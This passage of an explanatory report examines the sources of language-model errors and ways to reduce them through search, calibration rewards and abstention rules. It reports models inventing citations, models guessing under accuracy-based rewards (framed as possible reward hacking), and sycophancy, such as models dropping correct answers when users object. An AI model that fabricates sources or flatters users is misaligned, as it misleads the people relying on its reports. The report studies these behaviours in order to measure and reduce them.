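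DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model, so the two have the same number of parameters. V3's error therefore isn't a floor set by model size. Much of it is training-induced, although R1 also uses more computation on each answer.

### Answers that change after training

A model's training data contains no text written after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Some facts change after that date, and a model of any size will keep giving the old answers unless it gets newer information.

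The best joint error turns this into a floor. Suppose people ask the same yes-or-no questions before and after the cutoff, the right answer to 10% of them has changed, and nothing in the questions shows the date. Any predictor must be wrong about each changed question either before or after, so λ is at least 10%. No predictor's two errors can sum to less than λ, which means that

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h)

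A model that is perfect on the old questions is therefore wrong on at least 10% of the new ones. If the family contains a predictor that is right about everything else, λ is exactly 10%. The questions themselves haven't changed, so d is zero, and the upper bound is then also 10%.

Adding the date to each question lowers λ to zero, because a single predictor can then give the answer that was correct on that date. But every new question now carries a date that the model never saw in training, so d rises to its maximum for any family of predictors that can use dates, and the upper bound becomes useless. The date alone doesn't make the model's answers correct, because the model also needs information about what changed.

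Unlike a fact the model never saw, a fact that has changed since training has good evidence in the training data for an answer that is now wrong. A model can give the old answer with high confidence and still be calibrated on its training data. Spotting such an error requires knowing today's date and which facts tend to change.

Accuracy on questions about events after a model's training cutoff is only a rough measure of the cutoff's effect. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the OLMo 2 models did much worse on a quiz about later news than on questions about frequently mentioned entities, but the quiz questions may also have been harder.

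Loss on later text can mislead in the same way, because newer pages may be easier to predict, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B. A fairer test compares models with different training cutoffs on the same text. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that models trained only on older text did worse than models whose training data covered the test period. The gap widened as the test text got newer, and using larger models did not close it.

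### From documents to conversations

During pretraining, a model predicts each word from the preceding words in a document, but in use, many of the preceding words are its own, including any mistakes it has already made. Kalai and colleagues proved a bound on generated errors that assumes the training data consists of dialogues with the same mix of prompts that users send. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

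HalluHard tests models in conversations that start from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge looks for each cited work, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the work exists as described and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

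On the tasks that needed citations, answers later in a conversation contained more hallucinations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

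The rise in errors is also harder to interpret because follow-up questions about a legal case or a paper may ask for finer details, which would cause more errors even if the first answer had been perfect. Replacing the first answer with a correct one and then asking the same follow-up question would show how much of the rise comes from earlier mistakes.

A training cutoff probably explains few of these errors, because the research questions come from papers published no later than 2023 and the medical questions come from guidelines available before 2023.

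### What search fixes

Web search adds information to the input, so it can lower the error floor without changing the model's parameters. It can supply a fact that was missing from the training data, one the model had no room to store, or one that has changed since training. It also creates new ways to fail, because the model has to find the right source, open it and report it accurately.

On short factual questions, search removes most errors. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, whose creators estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty. HalluHard is much harder. The table gives hallucination rates on it from February 2026 for the two models tested both with and without search.

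| Model | Average | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. Error rates rose slightly for Claude on programming questions and for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, but these increases are small enough to be sampling noise.

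These rates can include true claims, because any claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The average also mixes shares of claims with shares of whole programming responses. On about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with human reviewers 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

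On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support:

| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
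| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four fifths of the wrong references for both Claude and GPT-5.2. It halved Claude's unsupported claims but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. In one unsupported claim, an unnamed model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

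More reasoning does not replace reading the source. DeepSeek-V3.2's average hallucination rate was 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it, even though thinking had fixed letter counting in an earlier DeepSeek model. A model can write out a word's spelling for itself, but the details of an obscure paper may not be in its parameters.

The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 may come partly from their choice of sources. Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from links in search results. A tool that opens PDFs might therefore remove some of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims without further training.

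## Do post-training rewards and accuracy scores create errors of their own?

Post-training can change how often a model answers without changing what it knows. If a reward or test score gives no credit for "I don't know", it favours guessing, and most guesses about facts the model doesn't know are wrong. These extra wrong answers are training-induced error, because the same model trained with a different reward could abstain. Proving that accuracy scores favour guessing is easier than establishing how many of a real model's errors they cause.

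### Why guessing beats abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that evaluating models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations. The proof uses a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The expected score of an answer is the probability that it is right, which is never negative, so answering is always at least as good as abstaining.

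If the question has a right answer, the best guess is strictly better. Suppose there are n plausible answers, and let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities, given everything the model has learned, that each one is right. At least one of them is right, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

If every probability were below 1/n, the sum would be below 1. At least one answer therefore has an expected score of 1/n or more, while abstaining scores zero.

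Accuracy scores favor guessing over abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of a test's 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 300 and scores 70% with no wrong answers. The second guesses, gets 60 of them right, and ranks higher with 76%, despite giving 240 wrong answers. A vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" may be true, but like an abstention, it earns no credit from a grader that expects a date.

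Kalai and colleagues point out that the result also applies to models with web search, since a search can fail to settle a question. It doesn't apply to questions with no right answer, where every response scores zero.

The proof is about scores, and a model will guess more only if training rewards the score or developers use it to choose between models. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often does reward such a score directly, giving 1 for matching the key and 0 for anything else. If the model answers with probability a, and its answers are right with probability p, its expected reward is ap. This rises with a whenever p is above zero, so training pushes the model towards answering. The push is proportional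 to p, so it is weak on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

### How ten influential tests grade abstentions

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests to see how common this scoring is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the other two were the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nine of the ten grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

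The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues chose these tests for their influence, so the count is weak evidence about tests in general. HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, and "I don't know" is often the right answer in one of them, a test of social bias. Wrong answers also do more harm on some tests than on others. A programmer can run a faulty patch and see it fail, but a reader may have no easy way to check a false date.

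HLE also scores models on calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. In 2025 most models had a calibration error above 70%. But Kalai and colleagues note that this score does not measure hallucination. A model that invents every answer and reports 0% confidence in each would have a calibration error of zero.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. Two charts compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. The average gap was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

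Maximizing a reward should be expected to do this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives the first a probability of q. Cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the true probability. The expected reward for a right answer is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. A model trained to maximize this reward would become certain of an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

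A model that always chooses the likelier answer makes fewer mistakes than one that samples its answers, so a model can lose calibration even as its error rate falls. The loss of calibration causes harm when someone relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

More recently, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses cross-entropy loss, like pretraining, so it still favours accurate probabilities.

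*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a more controlled test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further on the same data using demonstrations, more reinforcement learning, or DPO. Training on demonstrations restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning improved accuracy but barely changed how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Since model size and data were the same, much of the miscalibration must have been training-induced.

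Restoring calibration didn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The model's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the demonstrations for GSM8K were its own correct solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they were the dataset's original solutions. The training data also included tasks in which the model evaluates answers, so direct practice may explain some of the improvement in calibration.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only as an assistant replying to a user, which leaves the effect of the format unknown. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that the same instruction-tuned model is significantly more confident in the same answer when it appears as the model's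 own output than when the user supplies it.

### Fabricated citations at each stage of training

Invented references are a good test of what post-training adds, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The questions were split equally among well-known works, real but rarely cited works, and works that do not exist.

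The twelve models are four versions each of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B: the base model, the version after fine-tuning on demonstrations, the version after DPO, and the final release, which also went through reinforcement learning. A response counts as fabricated if it contains at least one invented citation. A response with no citations counts as honest.

On questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Base models fabricated less partly because they seldom cited anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. The base model's fabrication rate could hardly have exceeded 5.3% even if it had invented every citation.

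Most of the rise in fabrication came before any model received a reward, so rewards given to these models can't explain most of it. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 17 times as high both after DPO and in the final releases. The demonstrations might still reflect what human or automated graders liked, but the study didn't test this.

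The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One version of each question had no added instructions, and another asked for at least two academic citations.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change, in percentage points | −8.3 | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also made a large difference in each of the three subjects. To check whether longer answers simply leave more room for citations, Naboulsi asked for answers of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45% of these responses, 28 percentage points lower than when asked for citations.

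These figures depend on an automated judge that searched the web for the cited works. In a check against Naboulsi's labels for 150 citations, the judge flagged 78% of those labelled fabricated, and 78% of the citations it flagged had that label. No second person labelled the citations. The 47.8-point difference also includes a correction for citations that databases wrongly confirmed as real. Without that correction, the difference is 33.5 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

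### The prediction that failed

Before collecting any answers, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about rarely cited works. These works exist, but the model is unlikely to recall them, so it is especially prone to invent a reference. If models fabricated only because they couldn't recall the source, they should behave much the same on these questions as on questions about works that don't exist.

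The prediction failed. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 overall. For rarely cited works, this factor was 1.09 times as large as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so there may have been no difference. For nonexistent works, it was 0.70 times as large. Fabrication may have risen more slowly for these works because it started higher, but the study did not test that explanation.

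The first test was too small to settle the question because it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three more models raised this to 83%. With those models included, the factor for rarely cited works was 0.93 times the factor for well-known ones, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01, so the estimated difference was slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

This is evidence against the idea that post-training teaches models to invent sources mainly when they are stuck. It is weaker evidence against the idea that post-training simply rewards citing, because a grader that counts references without checking them would reward citations on every kind of question.

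Naboulsi built such a grader using only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they looked correctly formatted. It preferred the final release of OLMo 2 to the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the grader was rewarding the number of citations. This makes it plausible that post-training rewarded citations too, but it doesn't show that the reward models used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 had the same preference.

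### Instruction-following as a rival explanation

Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. When a user asks for two citations and the model can't recall or look up any, it can comply only by inventing them. Training of this kind could therefore lead to fabrication even if it never rewarded fake sources.

This explanation fits the results well. It accounts for the early rise, because models first learn to follow instructions during fine-tuning on demonstrations. It also fits the failed prediction, since a request for citations applies equally to famous and obscure works. The comparison with longer answers doesn't count against it, because that comparison separates a request for citations from a request for length, and both are instructions.

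One of the three added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated citations in 47.8% of its responses when it wasn't asked for citations and 71.7% when it was, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Developers sometimes include instructions and replies in pretraining text, which could have this effect. With all fifteen models included, post-training still changed the effect of asking for citations by 41.5 percentage points, but the base models as a group no longer fabricated much less when asked.

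A decisive experiment would change the reward during training. Developers could train two copies of a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations that exist. If only the first copy fabricated more citations than before, the reward would be the cause. If both did, instruction-following would be the more likely explanation. In either case, the fabrication would be training-induced as long as some other procedure could train the model to respond that it has no source.

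### Agreeing with mistaken users

A model can also give a wrong answer because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the accuracy of some assistants fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When users asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions.

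Rewards based on human ratings can train a model to agree with users' false beliefs even if no rater wants it to. Suppose a user states a false belief and then compares a reply that corrects it with one that agrees. With probability d, the user recognizes that the correction is right and prefers it; otherwise, the user prefers the reply that agrees. Agreement wins more often when d is below one half, so the reward favours agreement on the questions where people are least able to spot their own mistakes.

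OpenAI had a public failure of this type in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) writes in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that users had complained that the model was enthusiastic about even their harmful ideas. The company acknowledged relying too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes.

Sycophancy probably has causes other than human ratings. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models tended to repeat users' views even before training on human feedback. People often agree with each other in ordinary text, so models may learn some sycophancy by imitating that text.

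Much of the recent evidence concerns advice, where there may be no right answer. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave more considerations for a user's position than against it. Models released since 2024 showed only a small upward trend, which could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

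Developers can reduce sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports less sycophancy and less reinforcement of users' delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o. But it also reports that one model's behaviour completely reversed when it was accessed through the same API two months later. A single measurement of a commercial model can therefore go out of date without a visible change of version.

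### New facts and unanswerable questions

Fine-tuning on true statements can also cause errors. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it could already recall and facts that were new to it. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more about facts it could previously recall. Kalai and colleagues summarize the effect as hallucination first falling, then rising. Each new fact may train the model to state something that nothing else it has learned supports, and the model then does the same on other questions. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoids much of the rise in hallucination.

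Training models to reason can have a similar effect on questions that have no answer. Suppose a problem gives the speed of a train and asks how far it travels, without saying for how long. The model should reply that the problem can't be solved. In 2025, Linxin Song and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce models' refusal rate on such mathematics problems by more than 80%. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta reported that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should, even on mathematics and science questions.

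The scoring argument doesn't directly predict this loss of caution. If only right answers earn a reward, no response to an unanswerable question earns one, so the reward doesn't favor guessing over declining. But if every training problem has a solution, declining never earns a reward, and attempting an answer sometimes does. The model can learn a general habit of answering and carry it over to questions it should decline. Song and colleagues restored much of the lost caution by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable.

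More reinforcement learning does not always increase fabrication. In Naboulsi's study, the odds of fabricating a citation were the same after the final reinforcement learning stage as after DPO. However, the models already fabricated citations often before that final stage, and the task was different from mathematics.

### Which weaknesses have faded?

Several of these results describe models that are now old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across models to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the effect was left.

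| Status in September 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 |
| Weakened | 17 |
| Persisting | 8 |
| Strengthened | 3 |

High rates of invented references are among the findings that no longer hold for some recent models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works cited in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other recent models still did.

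Models still invent references on harder questions, however. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 gave many wrong references on HalluHard's more specialized research questions when it could not search the web. Queen and Zou likewise classify hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names as weakened but not gone. Naboulsi found high rates in open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and makes no claim about leading commercial models.

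The study's findings on flattery are mixed, although Gubailovsky's headline is that models flatter users more and more. Six of the study's eleven findings on sycophancy and deception have expired. One of the six is the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged, which produces factual errors and has mostly faded. Another of the eleven has strengthened: models praise a piece of work more when the user likes it.

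The 50 findings are not a random sample of weaknesses, because striking failures attract citations. Developers also have a reason to fix those failures, so less famous ones may last longer.

### Do incentives cause these errors or expose ignorance?

For questions that a model can't answer reliably, both ignorance and incentives contribute to the error rate, and their effects multiply:

wrong answers = share of questions the model can't answer × share of those it answers anyway × share of those answers that are wrong

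Suppose a model lacks the answers to 40% of questions, and 95% of its guesses are wrong. If it guesses on 30% of the questions it can't answer, it gives wrong answers to 11.4% of all questions. If post-training raises its guessing rate to 90%, its error rate triples to 34.2%, though the model knows as much as before. Teaching it half of the missing answers would halve the error rate to 17.1%, even if its guessing rate stayed at 90%.

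The pretraining theorems support the view that errors come from missing knowledge, because they show that a calibrated base model must make errors on facts missing from its data, even without any reward for guessing. Search provides further evidence. It removed most of the wrong references on HalluHard's research questions, presumably because a model that can find a source is less likely to invent one, whatever its training rewarded.

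The argument that incentives cause errors relies on cases where a model's behaviour changes but its knowledge doesn't. Asking for citations more than doubled fabrication in Naboulsi's post-trained models, even though their parameters were unchanged. This shows that missing knowledge alone doesn't determine the error rate, but it doesn't show that a reward created the tendency to fabricate.

Naboulsi also found signs that Tülu 3 8B processes real and invented citations differently. On questions it had not seen, a linear probe scored a random invented citation higher than a random real one 88.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a similar probe for question difficulty reached only 52.2%. The model may therefore already contain the information needed to avoid some fabrications. But a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal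 may be specific to references and need not mean that the model represents the invented ones as false.

Ignorance explains much less of sycophancy. If a model answers correctly and then abandons that answer when the user objects, more facts or parameters would not address the cause.

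## How many errors can be removed by rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty?

Saying "I don't know" instead of guessing reduces the number of false statements a model makes without adding to what it knows. A model could avoid every error by never answering, so the right answers it withholds must be counted too. In one experiment on small open models, a program withheld the answers that were probably wrong, which removed about three quarters of the wrong answers and about 30% of the right ones. Some leading models now give wrong answers to 5% or less of a set of difficult factual questions, but they leave many of those questions unanswered.

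### The confidence target

Accuracy scores favour guessing because a wrong answer costs nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

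This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Setting t = 0 gives the ordinary accuracy score.

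In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so answering is still better than abstaining when p exceeds t.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The rule is useful only if a model has a reasonable estimate of p. Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced a way to train such estimates in 2025, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question and answers it, then reasons about its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with a key and computes the reward:

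reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its true confidence. Since p² grows with p, it also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

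Some penalties for misplaced confidence can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, on average. The model could do better by giving a wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it, which would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining several facts. Rewarding only correctness gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03. On other kinds of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR. That is a large improvement, but the error is still too large to distinguish answers that are 75% likely to be right from those that are 90% likely.

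RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, but a separate program can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold t. The program can use a different threshold for each user, with no need to retrain the model.

### Rewarding abstention directly

TruthRL, which Zhepei Wei and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, trains models to decide when to abstain. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

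The training method samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The table shows how far the reward for each type of response is above or below the average.

| Response | Reward only for right answers | TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.875 | +1.375 |
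| Abstention | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Wrong answer | −0.125 | −0.625 |

Training makes responses with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. If the eight responses are a mix of wrong answers and abstentions, they all get the same ordinary reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. TruthRL still makes the abstentions more likely.

Wei and colleagues report that, across four sets of factual questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also raised truthfulness, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, by 21.1%.

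A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty may learn to abstain on everything. If most of its early answers are wrong, abstaining gets a higher average reward than answering, and once the model stops answering, it can't learn which questions it could get right. A 2026 study by Che and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse in this way.

### Incentives in the prompt

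Describing the rewards in the prompt takes fewer resources than changing the model's parameters. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, so the confidence target is 0.7. The prompt also asks for a stated confidence and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

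Zong and colleagues then made the model guess on every question it had declined, to check whether abstaining had avoided errors. Under a good policy, most of these guesses would be wrong. The table shows the results, as shares of all questions, for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts.

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 97% | 45% | 52% |
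| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% |

I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a fifth of the right ones. For this model, though, keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better. I-CALM did better than this confidence method with the other two models, and on average it separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was unreliable. Given that instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

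The points for abstaining had the largest effect of anything in the prompt. This could mean models weigh the stated rewards against their confidence, or only that they abstain more when the prompt mentions a reward for it.

### Do open models follow a stated scoring rule?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this by changing the confidence target while keeping the questions the same. The main test used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt included Kalai and colleagues' rule and, in some cases, a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as the target rises. The table shows the average abstention rates.

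| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but the size of the target had almost none. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at higher targets. Models also sometimes declined a question at one target but answered it at a stricter one. One model did this on 40% of the questions.

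Poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the target exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the twelve models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller set of questions. Yet when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

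At a target of 0.75, all twelve models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the target rose, but not enough, and at 0.75 and 0.9 they also scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using examples with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9. A lower target should lead to more answers, but at 0.3, a target it had not seen in training, the model answered only 17%. Training on four targets instead of two mostly corrected this, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

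Both trained models were still easy to disrupt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question made them answer about 93% of questions at a target of 0.75. They had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt more than to compare their confidence with a number. These were small training runs on one model, so other methods may work better. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single penalty performed well at high penalties, while one model trained for several penalties responded only weakly to them.

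### How many right answers does abstention cost?

A program, rather than the model, can apply the target. In Moon's version, the model must answer every question. It then judges in a new chat whether the answer is correct, and the program records the probability the model gives to "yes". The program uses questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimate of how often such answers are right. It releases the answer only if the estimate is above t.

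The next table shows the trade-off between errors and coverage, the share of questions answered. It is based on averages for the twelve models on 500 questions, so the figures are approximate. The last three columns are shares of all questions.

| Target | Answers that are right | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 47% | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 33% | 13% | 54% |
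| 0.75 | 82% | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 4% | 0.4% | 96% |

A target of 0.5 removes 40 percentage points of wrong answers and 14 points of right ones. If the program had withheld the same number of answers at random, 24% of all questions would still have wrong answers and only 22% would have right ones. The model's confidence in its own answers therefore helps separate wrong answers from right ones, but it is far from perfect, since some right answers are removed and some wrong ones remain.

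The loss of right answers grows quickly as the target gets stricter. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.75 removes 10 points of wrong answers and 19 points of right ones. Even at 0.9, about one in nine released answers is wrong. Some of these may be popular misconceptions or confusions caused by limited memory, and others may be right answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

No target raises the share of right answers above 47%, because abstention can't supply a missing fact.

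These results somewhat overstate how well the program works, because the questions with known answers came from the same test. When the program learned its estimates from easier trivia questions and then judged PopQA answers, it released too many. At a target of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining. So a program that decides when to abstain is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

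The best public record of how leading models handle this trade-off comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models must answer without tools. According to the company's announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), models gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer and get zero for abstaining. The overall score is scaled from −100 to 100 and, like TruthRL's reward, implies a confidence target of 0.5.

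The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. For example, a model with 57% accuracy fails to answer 43% of the questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 86%, it answers 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions wrongly.

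The rate measures a tendency to guess, so it can stay the same while errors fall. If that model's accuracy rose to 80% and its hallucination rate remained at 86%, it would answer only 17% of all questions wrongly. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters.

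### Leading models since November 2025

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so nearly all the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis reports as both 26% and 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were over three times as high.

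Early progress came mostly from answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%.

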